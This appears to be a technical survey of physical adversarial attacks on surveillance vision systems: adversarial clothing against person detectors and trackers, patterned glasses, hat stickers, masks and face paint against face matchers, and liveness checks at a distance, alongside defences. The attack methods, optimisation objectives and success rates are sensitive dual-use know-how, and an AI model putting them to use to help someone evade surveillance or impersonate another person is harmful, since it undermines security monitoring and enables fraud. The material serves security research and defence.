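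The physical tests used a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The attack succeeded against YOLOv5 in 74.8% of trials, each of which was a single image. In 392 of 525 images, the detector's score for the person was below the threshold of 0.5. The average score fell from 0.84 in ordinary clothes to 0.39. The detector still found the person in the other 133 images, or 25%, the same rate as in the invented example. The success rate alone doesn't show whether these detections came in clusters, so under a three-of-ten rule the alarm could sound in anywhere from a quarter to about half of windows.

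The ten physical videos are more informative. YOLOv5 detected the wearer in 9% of frames when standing and 36% when walking, compared with 100% in ordinary clothes. Huang and colleagues think that large movements hide parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body. If frames were independent, a three-of-ten rule would catch a walking wearer in 75% of windows. The garment still hid walking wearers clearly better than the older Adversarial Texture and *AdvReal* garments, with which the wearer was detected in 53% and 57% of frames.

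Whether an adversarial pattern hides its wearer depends on the viewing angle, so results in consecutive frames are correlated, which probably helps the defender. At 3 metres, patterns made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most sides but almost never from a few angles behind the wearer. Someone who walks away from the camera at such an angle would be detected in many frames in a row.

Huang and colleagues measured the runs of missed frames in a simulated street crossing. Against YOLOv2, the longest unbroken run was typically about 11 frames, and at most about 29. At 25 frames a second, the rate of the camera in the physical tests, 11 frames last less than half a second, so software that checks two frames a second would lose at most one of the frames it checks. A run of 11 also does not show that the misses are correlated. If a detector independently misses someone in 90% of frames, a sequence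 of 100 frames will usually contain a run of more than 20 misses. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of adding only the part of the method that favours long runs, but they report only the single-frame success rate, which rose from 82.8% to 85.4%, so the test does not show how much this part lengthens the runs.

They also ran the pattern against four trackers.

| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothes | Tracking failures, AdvSerial | Longest gap, ordinary clothes | Longest gap, AdvSerial |
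| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 56.7% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend on the detector's boxes and failed when it did, although ByteTrack also uses boxes with low scores. QDTrack, which compares the appearance of objects across frames, lost the wearer more often than usual but not for longer. *AdvReal*'s pattern worked better against it, at 36.9%. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected because it doesn't use a detector. It follows whatever someone has marked in an earlier frame, so it can keep following a marked person but can't find a new one.

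The evidence that the garment defeats a detector that uses several frames is weaker. Huang and colleagues tested Sparse4D-v3, which combines frames over time and is designed for self-driving cars, on a standard set of driving scenes. The reported success rate was 65.8%, compared with 36.0% with no attack, so the pattern added about 30 points. The pattern from the 2019 T-shirt study did about as well (64.6%) with no special provision for long gaps, so the design for long runs can't be the main reason for the result. The garment's resistance to a patch filter is clearer, since NAPGuard found its pattern in only 1 of 525 images, compared with 352 for *AdvReal*'s.

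Changing the detector limited the attack more than checking several frames did. In simulation, YOLOv8 still detected 64% of people despite a pattern made for YOLOv2, and YOLOv12 detected 92%.

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) also optimises clothing over whole sequences. In an example of 327 walking frames, the detector's confidence stayed near zero, while with Adversarial Texture it swung between low and high. Judging an attack on temporal confirmation requires this kind of evidence, but the example is only one sequence. If such results hold up on real video, requiring detections in several frames from one camera will give little protection.

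### Attacks on the tracker itself

An attacker can also corrupt the links between boxes. In tracker hijacking, a method from Jia and colleagues, a patch erases an object's true box for a few frames and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker links the false box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving in that direction. When the attack stops, the track has drifted too far to match the real object, so the tracker has to start a new one. On 20 driving clips, fooling the detector this way for three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while only erasing the box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. These attacks were digital. *ControlLoc* (2024) hijacks trackers with a physical patch, also in driving.

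Hijacking is more dangerous for a car than for a security camera. A car may brake for a vehicle that isn't there, but a person on a security camera reappears as a new track after six frames, or a fifth of a second. The new track restarts any count of detections that the software keeps per track, and a name attached to the old track may end up on the wrong person. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) applied such attacks to pedestrian tracking, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) targets newer trackers that keep a memory of each object from frame to frame.

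Some attacks on trackers need no pattern. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), attackers transfer their track to someone else just by how they move. In simulation, this worked every time against SORT, a simple tracker, and up to 93% of the time against five others. In real trials, it worked up to 45% of the time. The detector makes no mistake in this attack, so neither a patch filter nor a more robust detector would stop it.

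An attacker who controls the video signal can alter every frame directly. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, computed one faint change, mostly in the background, that removes detection boxes when added to every frame, and tested it on surveillance footage. They note that changes computed separately for each frame tend to flicker, which makes them easier to notice. A printed pattern avoids this problem because it is the same in every frame.

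### Checking for consistency

Several defences look for events that shouldn't happen in normal video. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares the detector's current output with that for an earlier frame, and flags a possible patch if objects suddenly vanish. This method suits a car that drives up to a patch, but it would probably miss a person who enters the view already wearing one, because the detector wouldn't have detected them in any earlier frame.

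PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues present in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks whether an object moves like the thing the detector takes it for. It classifies each track from the position and shape of its boxes alone, and raises an alarm if the result disagrees with the detector. It caught up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks, with false alarms on at most 5% of normal tracks. Against adaptive attacks, which also manipulated the boxes, it caught 85.6%, or 99% when it could use the speed of the car carrying the camera. A fixed security camera doesn't move, so it can't provide this extra information. More importantly, PercepGuard looks for objects with the wrong label, so it can't detect an attack that hides a person completely and leaves no track to check.

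Another adaptive attack, *FlyTrap* (2025), did much better. It attacks cameras that follow a single target, and PercepGuard flagged one version of it only 2.8% of the time, less than the 5% false-alarm rate that Man and colleagues accepted. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a defence that compares motion with appearance and corrects the label when they conflict. The defence produced the right label 92.1% of the time under ordinary attacks but only 72.4% under adaptive ones.

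*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model to find the parts of an object, such as a person's limbs, and matches them to the detector's and tracker's output. It also checks how the parts behave over time. The system detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with 3.29% false positives. It seems better suited to surveillance, since arms and legs without a box around them would suggest a hidden person. But it would fail if the pattern also fooled the model that finds the parts, which might happen with clothing that covers most of the body.

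A second camera can provide more independent evidence than extra frames from the first. If each of two cameras sounds the alarm in 47% of windows and their errors are independent, at least one sounds it in 72%. False alarms roughly double, which is acceptable when they start at 0.01%. Requiring both cameras to sound the alarm would reduce false alarms but detect the wearer in less than a quarter of windows. Errors from cameras on opposite sides of a room are probably fairly independent when the clothing fails from certain angles, and less so when it works from all of them. Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras but did not test them. Man and colleagues cite a system that compares cameras to detect when someone has disabled one, but note that subtler attacks can evade it.

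### False alarms, brief appearances and delay

The more detections a rule requires, the longer the alarm takes. If a detector finds an object in a share $p$ of frames, it needs $k/p$ frames on average to collect $k$ detections. With $k=3$, that is 3.3 frames for an object it finds 90% of the time and 12 frames for one it finds 25% of the time. At two frames a second, 12 frames take six seconds, and the person may have left the view by then. An object visible in only two frames can never trigger the alarm. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) therefore measured how long its system took to reach five successive detections, as well as how many guns it found.

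Processing more frames per second reduces the delay, but the frames are then more alike and their errors more correlated. Lowering the confidence threshold often makes better use of temporal confirmation. Suppose that in the invented example a lower threshold raises detection of the person with the patch from 25% to 40% of frames, and false detections from 1% to 3%. If the frames are independent, the three-of-ten rule then detects the person in 83% of windows instead of 47%, but false alarms rise from two to about 48 a day. A lower threshold might work against Huang and colleagues' garment, since the average score in their physical images was only 0.11 below the threshold.

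An operator can also set different confirmation rules for different responses. In Olmos and colleagues' system, which has graded alarm levels, a detection that the second detector confirms in a single frame already calls for a human check, so a person can still review a brief appearance. Only a detection confirmed in five frames raises the highest alarm.

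## Glasses, hats and stickers against face matching

A surveillance system can detect and track a person on a watchlist in every frame and still raise no alert if the face matcher fails to link their face to their enrolled photograph. Most attacks on matchers therefore cover part of the face or head with a computed pattern. The best-known attacks date from 2016 to 2021 and fooled networks that are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but later attacks still build on their methods.

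### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed computed patterns on the frames of glasses. The networks they attacked did not compare embeddings. Each was a classifier with a fixed list of people (10 in one case, 143 in the other) and gave everyone on the list a probability for each photograph. The attack used a loss that is small when the network confidently names person $c$ in photograph $x$:

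$$\ell(x,c)=-\log p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability the network gives to that person. At 90% the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is 4.6. To dodge recognition, the program makes the loss for the wearer, $w$, as large as possible. To impersonate someone, it makes the loss for the target, $t$, as small as possible:

$$r_{\text{dodge}}=\arg\max_r\sum_{x\in X}\ell(x+r,w),\qquad r_{\text{impersonate}}=\arg\min_r\sum_{x\in X}\ell(x+r,t)$$

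The change $r$ affects only the frames. The set $X$ contains multiple photographs of the wearer so that the pattern doesn't depend on a single picture. The program also used the smoothness and printability terms that Thys and colleagues later adopted for their patch.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses and stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. In five of the six dodging tests, the network named someone else in at least 97% of photographs. In the sixth, frames of the original size failed every time, and larger ones succeeded in 80% of photographs. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to associate glasses with that wearer, the only one of the ten people it was trained to recognize who wore them in the training photographs.

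Impersonation was much less reliable. The last column of the table counts only photographs in which the target's probability exceeded a threshold. At that threshold, each network accepted about 92% of correct matches and almost never mistook one person for another when nobody was trying to fool it.

| Wearer | People on the network's list | Named as the target | Named as the target, above the threshold |
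| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| B | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| C | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers chose the targets at random, and the results seem to depend mostly on the pairing of wearer and target.

The physical test didn't include plain or randomly coloured frames, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. In a digital test on Face++, a commercial service, randomly coloured frames dodged recognition in several images. Sharif and colleagues also succeeded in all four impersonations they tried on Face++, averaging 25 to 134 queries each, but only with image files and ten people enrolled. They expected a street camera to be harder to fool, because the attacker can't control the light or the distance.

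Researchers later tried to make the accessories less noticeable. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a network on pictures of real glasses to generate the patterns. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) also lists attacks that use face masks and bandages.

### Hats and masks against embeddings

Most passers-by aren't on a watchlist, so a watchlist system can't use a classifier that always names someone. It can use a matcher that compares embeddings, such as ArcFace, which Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked in *AdvHat* with a printed sticker on a hat. They optimised the sticker to minimise the cosine similarity between the wearer's enrolled embedding and the embedding of the face with the sticker, averaged over small random changes in how the sticker bends and sits (a form of expectation over transformation).

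Komkov and Petiushko tested the sticker on ten people aged 5 to 36. Compared with wearing the hat alone, adding the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 in most cases. Nine of the ten scored below 0.2. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it would depend on the similarity threshold for a match. They put that threshold at 0.328 to 0.823 for ArcFace, depending on how many false matches the operator accepts. ArcFace would have rejected all nine even at the lowest threshold in that range.

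In further photographs of four people, the sticker still worked with other head positions and lighting, though less strongly. It also had a weaker effect on other matchers. Komkov and Petiushko photographed each wearer with a blank sticker to adjust their simulation, but they don't report the similarity for those photographs. The comparison with a bare hat therefore doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the forehead.

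Each of these stickers was computed for one person. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) computed a single pattern for everyone, using 500 photographs of 100 people and a 3D reconstruction of each face to fit the mask. In a trial that imitated a security camera, the system identified 3.34% of participants wearing a mask printed with this pattern and at least 83.34% of those wearing other masks. The other masks included a standard disposable one, one in random colours and one showing the lower half of another person's face. These controls are much better than those in the earlier studies.

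Zolfi and colleagues also measured identification per person instead of per frame. They used temporal confirmation, counting a person as identified if the system recognised them in a set number of frames within a window.

### Why dodging is easier than impersonation

Suppose a matcher has a threshold of 0.40 and normally gives a wearer a similarity score of 0.62 against their own enrolled photograph. An accessory that lowers the score to 0.31 prevents the match. The face can now resemble anyone except someone else on the list.

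To impersonate someone, the wearer must raise the similarity to that person's embedding above 0.40, usually from near zero. A similarity of 0.62 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees between two embeddings, 0.40 to 66 degrees and zero to 90 degrees. The impersonator therefore has to turn the embedding at least 24 degrees straight towards the target, while the dodger has to turn it about 15 degrees in any direction that leads away from the enrolled embedding.

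There are also far more wrong directions to push a face than right ones. Embeddings often have 512 numbers, and the similarity between two random directions in 512 dimensions is typically within about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.04$ of zero. The threshold of 0.40 is about nine times as far from zero, so an arbitrary push would almost never bring a face close to one chosen stranger. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, and some people look alike, which may help explain why some pairs in the glasses experiment worked every time while others hardly worked.

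### What a watchlist changes

Each face that passes a watchlist camera goes through thousands of comparisons. Suppose that the matcher wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons and that the watchlist has 10,000 entries. If the errors are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one entry is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx0.01$$

or about 1%. The chance of matching one chosen entry is still one in a million, so matching anyone at all is about 10,000 times as likely. This matters for an office door that opens for any of 10,000 employees, because an attacker doesn't need to pick the employee in advance. On a police watchlist, it mainly produces false alerts.

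A false alert for 1% of passers-by would be ten times the limit that British Transport Police set for most scenarios. To stay within that limit with a watchlist of 10,000 entries, the matcher could make at most about one false match in 10 million comparisons. London had 10 false alerts in 3 million faces with a watchlist of about 17,000, or roughly one in 5 billion comparisons.

Operators can reduce false matches with a better matcher or a higher threshold, but a higher threshold also makes dodging easier. If the threshold in the example were 0.55 instead of 0.40, the wearer would need to lower their similarity score by only 0.07 instead of 0.22. The BBC correspondent's narrow match in London suggests that correct matches sometimes exceed the threshold by only a small margin.

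In the 2016 experiment, a dodge succeeded whenever the network named another person. Against a watchlist, the wearer must also avoid matching any other entry, since that would still raise an alert. The officer's check should catch many impersonations, but it can't catch a successful dodge because there is no match to check.

### A patch built from scores alone

The researchers who made the glasses, hat and mask all used the gradient of a network they had access to. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a forehead patch, GaP, built from similarity scores alone. The program starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random additions, gets the matcher's score for each one, and keeps the addition that lowers the similarity most. It repeats this over 10,000 to 20,000 queries (the paper gives both figures).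 Query limits on commercial services would slow such a search to minutes or hours but not necessarily prevent it.

The scores came from a version of ArcFace, which is publicly available, so an attacker could have used its gradient anyway. The more important test is therefore whether the patch works on a matcher that was not used in the search. Kaznacheev and colleagues first tested this on standard photographs, adding the patch digitally. The table shows how often two photographs of the same person scored below the matcher's threshold.

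| Added to the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet (not used in the search) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The patch transferred well to FaceNet, a 2015 model, but FaceNet was easy to fool. Another person's forehead, with no optimisation, had most of the same effect. The 86.4% result is therefore weaker evidence that computed patterns transfer well than it appears.

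For the physical test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by no more than 15 degrees. Each video lasted a minute. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. A frame seems to have counted as a misidentification if the wearer's face matched a stranger in a large photograph collection more closely than it matched the wearer's own ten reference photographs. The face in such a frame could still be similar enough to the wearer's own photograph to pass the threshold for a watchlist alert.

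Kaznacheev and colleagues report no physical results without the patch or with a plain patch, so the videos don't show how much the pattern added. ArcFace still ranked the wearer's own photographs first in about a third of frames. The paper doesn't say whether the similarity in those frames was above the threshold, but if it was, a minute of video would give the system many chances for a match.

The patch is also easy to see, and Kaznacheev and colleagues expect that people would notice it in many real settings. They did not test commercial matchers or transformers, a newer type of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image to each other.

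### Painted faces

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) did test transformers, and used a larger group of people. The researchers computed simple patterns that someone can paint on a face by hand, and chose the ones that worked best across several matchers. Twenty volunteers then posed without paint, with a random pattern and with two computed ones. The researchers took 1,120 photographs, from two distances and with the head in five positions.

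The table gives the share of comparisons in which the matcher correctly recognised two photographs as the same person. Some rows average two or three matchers.

| Matcher | No paint | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet (two versions) | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Two networks trained on artificial faces | 99% | 90% | 73% |
| IResNet-50 | 99% | 96% | 80% |
| Three transformers | 100% | 98% | 93% |
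| IResNet-100 | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| IResNet-18 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

On average, the best pattern prevented about one match in five, and random paint prevented about one in twenty. The simulation had predicted a far larger effect. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an AI image generator to paint the best pattern onto photographs, the ten matchers recognised only 26% of pairs. The simulation ranked the three physically tested patterns in the right order, so it may still help in choosing what to test on real faces, but its success rates do not predict the real ones.

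Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are considerably more robust than conventional networks, which is true on average. But two conventional networks, IResNet-18 and IResNet-100, did better than any of the three transformers, so an operator who simply chose a transformer would have missed the most robust matcher in this test. The three IResNets in the table share a basic design and a training dataset, yet the middle-sized one was much easier to fool than the other two.

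*FACESEC*, a 2021 evaluation of five face recognition systems, found that attackers without access to the target model gain much more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data. The paint results suggest that knowing the general family of networks may not be enough. A search against one of the transformers produced the best pattern, yet that transformer still recognised 91% of pairs.

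The test conditions probably made the attack look weaker than it would be against a long watchlist. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers set each matcher's threshold using unpainted photographs of the same volunteers, who were easy to tell apart. The paint moved the similarities clearly towards the threshold but often not past it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the paint might work better against a system that searches a huge gallery, which is consistent with the watchlist arithmetic. Several volunteers reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while their faces were painted, but this is anecdotal, and a phone's sensors differ from a security camera's.

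### A test on a commercial service

Published physical tests of commercial face recognition are rare. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, describes one in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, MITRE's red team, which attacks systems to test them, tried to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another specific person.

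The team had a valid account with the service and used queries to learn which identities it could recognise. The team then trained a substitute model on public data, used that model to compute a pattern, printed the pattern and placed it in front of the camera. According to MITRE, the service made the intended misidentifications. A physical transfer attack has therefore worked against a commercial product at least once, and it achieved impersonation, which is the harder goal.

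The entry doesn't give the service's name, the number of participants, the success rate, the camera distance or whether a liveness check was running, so it is hard to judge how serious the attack was. A passer-by wouldn't have an account on a police system or know who is on the watchlist. The result is more relevant to services that sell access to many customers, since any of them could study the matcher in the same way.

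Another case in the catalogue shows that fraudsters may not need computed patterns. A man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wigs in the selfies he sent to the identity service ID.me. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. The matcher correctly found that the licence and the selfie showed the same face, but the identity check accepted a forged document as proof of whose face it was.

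### From the laboratory to the street

The wearers in these physical trials cooperated fully, and in the glasses, hat and GaP tests they mostly faced the camera and kept the pattern in view. Someone walking past an overhead camera would show it less of the face and might be several times as far away. Distance blurs the pattern, which should weaken a dodging attack, but it also blurs the face, so the similarity score is closer to the match threshold even without the pattern. None of these trials measured which effect is stronger at the edge of a camera's useful range.

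The tests also had few wearers, with 3 for the glasses, 10 each for the hat and GaP, and 20 for the paint. That is too few to tell whether an accessory works equally well for people of different ages or skin colours. The hat sticker lowered the similarity by less than 0.5 for only two people, both of them children.

A guard or police officer near the camera may notice a patterned sticker or a painted face even when the software raises no alert. They are less likely to notice glasses or a mask. The 2016 study did not test whether people found the glasses suspicious, but Sharif and colleagues ran a user study on how noticeable their 2018 glasses were. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that covering the face would usually give stronger anonymity than their paint. Computed patterns therefore make most sense where a full covering would attract attention or break a rule.

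### Defences for covered faces

Some defences look for objects covering the face, since most of these attacks rely on them. A separate network can mark which pixels belong to glasses, a mask or some other object before the matcher computes an embedding. At a controlled door, the system can then refuse entry until the person removes the object. A street camera system can't do this, but it can record that it had no clear view of the face. That record would at least separate people the matcher couldn't assess from those it compared properly and didn't find on the list.

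Treating every covered face as suspicious would not work in a crowd. If a fifth of the 3 million faces scanned in London had been partly covered, the police would have had 600,000 people to check. Occlusion detection also depends on recognising the covering, so a network trained to find masks and hats might miss face paint.

The matcher can instead ignore the covered area and compare only what remains. If it finds the whole area correctly, the computed pattern works no better than a plain covering of the same size. This could help a great deal against the mask in Zolfi and colleagues' trial, where the system identified at least 83% of people in the other masks but only 3% in the computed one. A plain covering still makes matching harder, because it leaves less of the face to compare. An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to fool the network that finds the covering.

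Another option is to change the enrolled embeddings. Zolfi and colleagues added simulated masks to photographs of 100 people and compared two ways of enrolling them.

| Face shown to the matcher | Similarity, enrolled without masks | Similarity, enrolled with and without masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 0.732 | 0.682 |
| Blue mask | 0.399 | 0.547 |
| Black mask | 0.407 | 0.549 |
| White mask | 0.428 | 0.561 |

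Including masked photographs recovered almost half of the similarity lost to a blue mask, and lowered similarity by only 0.05 for an uncovered face. An operator could do this without retraining the matcher. But the comparison used plain masks, so it doesn't show how much the change helps against a computed pattern. Lowering the threshold for covered faces would be simpler, but it would increase false matches, especially with a long watchlist.

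Developers can also add glasses, masks and patches to the matcher's training photographs so that the network learns to rely on the visible parts of the face. The coverings have to appear on many different people, or the network may learn to treat them as part of someone's identity, as Sharif and colleagues suspect theirs did with the one person who wore glasses. As with person detectors, training on computed patterns should protect better than training on ordinary coverings, but developers would have to attack the retrained matcher again to measure how much.

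## Detecting photographs and masks at surveillance distance

Software that looks for objects covering a face does little against a photograph or a lifelike mask, because it detects both as faces. Liveness checks are meant to tell them from real people. Most of these checks come from phones and self-service gates, where one person stands within a metre of the camera and wants to be recognised. They work very well in those conditions. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (Khan, 2026) describes a small network that classifies a single image. It made no errors on two older collections of printed and on-screen faces, and its accuracy was 95.45% on a newer collection with 14 kinds of attack. In video surveillance, a passer-by is further from the camera, keeps moving and has no reason to cooperate.

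### What the checks look for

Printing a face or showing it on a screen loses fine detail and adds traces such as ripples and colour shifts. Texture checks look for these differences. Yu, Zhao and Lei (2022), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, warn that such checks need high-resolution images and reject many real people without them. British Transport Police ask for 20 to 100 pixels between the eyes. Human eyes are about 63 mm apart, so each pixel covers 0.6 to 3 mm of face, which is wider than a skin pore or a dot of ink.

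Depth checks use the fact that photographs and screens are flat. Some cameras measure depth directly, either by timing how long light takes to return (time of flight) or by projecting a pattern and measuring how the face distorts it (structured light). With an ordinary camera, a network has to estimate depth from the picture. Developers train it to produce a relief map for a real face and a map of zeros for a flat fake, by minimising

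$$L=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{i,j}-D^*_{i,j}\right)^2$$

where $D_{i,j}$ is the predicted depth at one point of an $H$ by $W$ map and $D^*_{i,j}$ is the correct value. Neither approach does much against a well-shaped mask, which has a nose and cheeks in the right places.

Infrared checks compare materials, since skin reflects infrared light differently from paper or plastic. The lamp's light has to reach the face, though, and at 10 metres a face receives about a hundredth of the light it would at 1 metre. Yu and colleagues rate the main types of camera as follows.

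| Camera | At a distance | Against photographs | Against screens | Against 3D masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary colour | Good | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Depth, time of flight | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Depth, structured light | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Infrared | Poor | Good | Good | Medium |
| Colour and infrared | Medium | Good | Good | Good |
| Colour, infrared and depth | Good | Good | Good | Good |

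These ratings mostly reflect phones and access control, so "good" at a distance may not mean much across a station concourse.

Pulse checks use an ordinary camera to detect the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. The software averages the colour over part of the face in each frame and looks for a regular rhythm. A mask hides this rhythm. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) lists texture as a defence against low-quality masks only, but pulse combined with estimated depth as a defence against high-quality masks too.

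*Contactless Vital Signs Monitoring From Videos Recorded With Digital Cameras* reports that in most experiments the camera is 0.5 to 3 metres from someone who sits as still as possible. Head movement, changing light and poor video disturb the signal. A pulse of 75 beats a minute repeats 1.25 times a second, and measuring it takes more than two frames per beat, so software that checks two frames a second can't measure it.

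Motion checks compare neighbouring frames. When a flat photograph moves, all its points shift in a simple pattern, while a real face also changes shape. In *Flow Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Jabbar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave a network a map of this movement along with the picture. The average of its two error rates fell from 1.25% to 0.42% on a collection filmed with phones, but only from 6.11% to 5.65% on the 14-attack collection that Khan used. Yu and colleagues add that video replays and moving photographs can confuse motion checks.

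A check for blinking, a more specific kind of motion, needs several seconds of video because people blink every two to four seconds, according to *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026). A passer-by may be in view for only five seconds. An open eye is also only about 3 pixels high when there are 20 pixels between the eyes.

A phone app can prompt its user to nod, smile or turn their head, or can flash colours on the screen and check for their reflection. This makes a prepared fake harder to use. An ordinary surveillance camera can't prompt passers-by in this way, so detecting a fake depends mostly on what a network can learn from small, blurred pictures.

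### Fakes in front of real surveillance cameras

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing*, collected surveillance footage of real and fake faces in a dataset called SuHiFiMask. They rented 40 places, including cafes, cinemas, car parks and security lanes, and filmed 101 people with seven models of surveillance camera. The people walked set routes, blocked each other from view, ate and chatted. They filmed by day and night, in sun, wind, cloud and snow. Real and fake faces appear together in the 10,195 videos, at distances of more than 3 metres.

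The fakes include 232 three-dimensional masks: 93 of plaster, 93 of resin, 23 of silicone, and 23 that cover or replace the whole head. Another 200 are flat attacks using posters, life-size cut-outs and screens. The remaining two fakes are adversarial accessories, a hat and a face mask.

In their first test, Fang and colleagues trained each network on close-range pictures from one of two 2012 collections, CASIA-MFSD or Replay-Attack, and tested it on the other collection and on SuHiFiMask. The table gives the average of two error rates, the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected. Guessing would score 50%.

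| Network | Trained on CASIA-MFSD, tested on Replay-Attack | Trained on CASIA-MFSD, tested on SuHiFiMask | Trained on Replay-Attack, tested on CASIA-MFSD | Trained on Replay-Attack, tested on SuHiFiMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 36.3% | 44.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% |
| Transformer | 34.9% | 42.8% | 44.8% | 45.9% |
| CDCN (estimates depth) | 15.6% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 41.4% |
| Auxiliary (estimates depth) | 27.6% | 43.8% | 28.4% | 39.6% |

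ResNet18, a standard image network, already did poorly on an unfamiliar close-range collection. CDCN was much better there but lost most of its advantage on SuHiFiMask, where no network did much better than guessing. Fang and colleagues blame low resolution, motion blur and obstructions. But the two older collections contain only photographs and screens, while most of the fake faces in SuHiFiMask are masks. Some of the drop is therefore probably due to the unfamiliar attacks rather than the distance.

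Training on SuHiFiMask itself helps greatly. When trained and tested on different people, ResNet18 accepted 13.6% of fakes and rejected 11.6% of real faces. The same network did far better on three close-range collections, though Fang and colleagues show those results only in a chart. CDCN's average error was about 20% on SuHiFiMask, whereas Yu and colleagues report an average error of 1.0% for it in a standard test on close-range phone videos.

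Fang and colleagues also left one kind of mask out of training at a time. ResNet18 then accepted 8.5% to 17.5% of the unfamiliar masks for three of the four kinds, and 43% for the fourth, which covers or replaces the whole head. They explain that these fakes have no visible edge around the face, so the network can't use a mask's outline to detect them.

### A challenge about blur

The best published results on SuHiFiMask come from a competition that the same group ran in 2023. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge* that 180 teams entered and nine made the final ranking. Software scored each image's quality from 0 to 1. The organizers used images scoring at least 0.4 for training, those from 0.3 to 0.4 for development, and those below 0.3 for testing.

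A team from Baidu won, with an APCER (fakes accepted) of 5.07% and a BPCER (real faces rejected) of 4.38%. The team used a large transformer and gradually added the training images that were hardest for the network. The ninth team had an APCER of 15.47% and a BPCER of 8.53%.

The winning result is impressive for such poor images, but the training and test sets contain the same 101 people, types of mask, scenes and kinds of weather. The organisers split the images by quality, so a sharp frame from someone's walk could be in the training set and a blurred frame from the same walk in the test set. The challenge therefore measured how well a network copes with poor image quality, but not whether it could detect unfamiliar types of mask, a task on which ResNet18 had done very badly.

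A study outside the challenge suggests that much of the progress came from larger networks and better training. In *Distributional Estimation of Data Uncertainty for Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing*, Huang (2023) trained a large transformer with no special method for blur, and its average error on the challenge's test images was 9.13%. Fang and colleagues' transformer had an error of 16.78% on nearly the same test. Huang then had the network estimate how uncertain each picture was, so that poor pictures influenced training less. This change and averaging over altered copies of each test image together lowered the error only to 8.70%.

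### What these error rates mean in a crowd

Suppose that one face in 10,000 is a fake. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is probably low in most places. Among 10,000 faces, the winning network would wrongly flag 4.38% of the 9,999 real ones, or about 438 people. It would catch the single fake about 95% of the time. That makes 438 false flags for each fake that passes the camera and about 461 for each one caught. The share of flags that are right is

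$$\frac{\pi(1-\text{APCER})}{\pi(1-\text{APCER})+(1-\pi)\,\text{BPCER}}=\frac{0.0001\times0.9493}{0.0001\times0.9493+0.9999\times0.0438}\approx0.2\%$$

where $\pi$ is the share of faces that are fake. If one face in 1,000 were fake, there would still be about 46 false flags for each fake caught.

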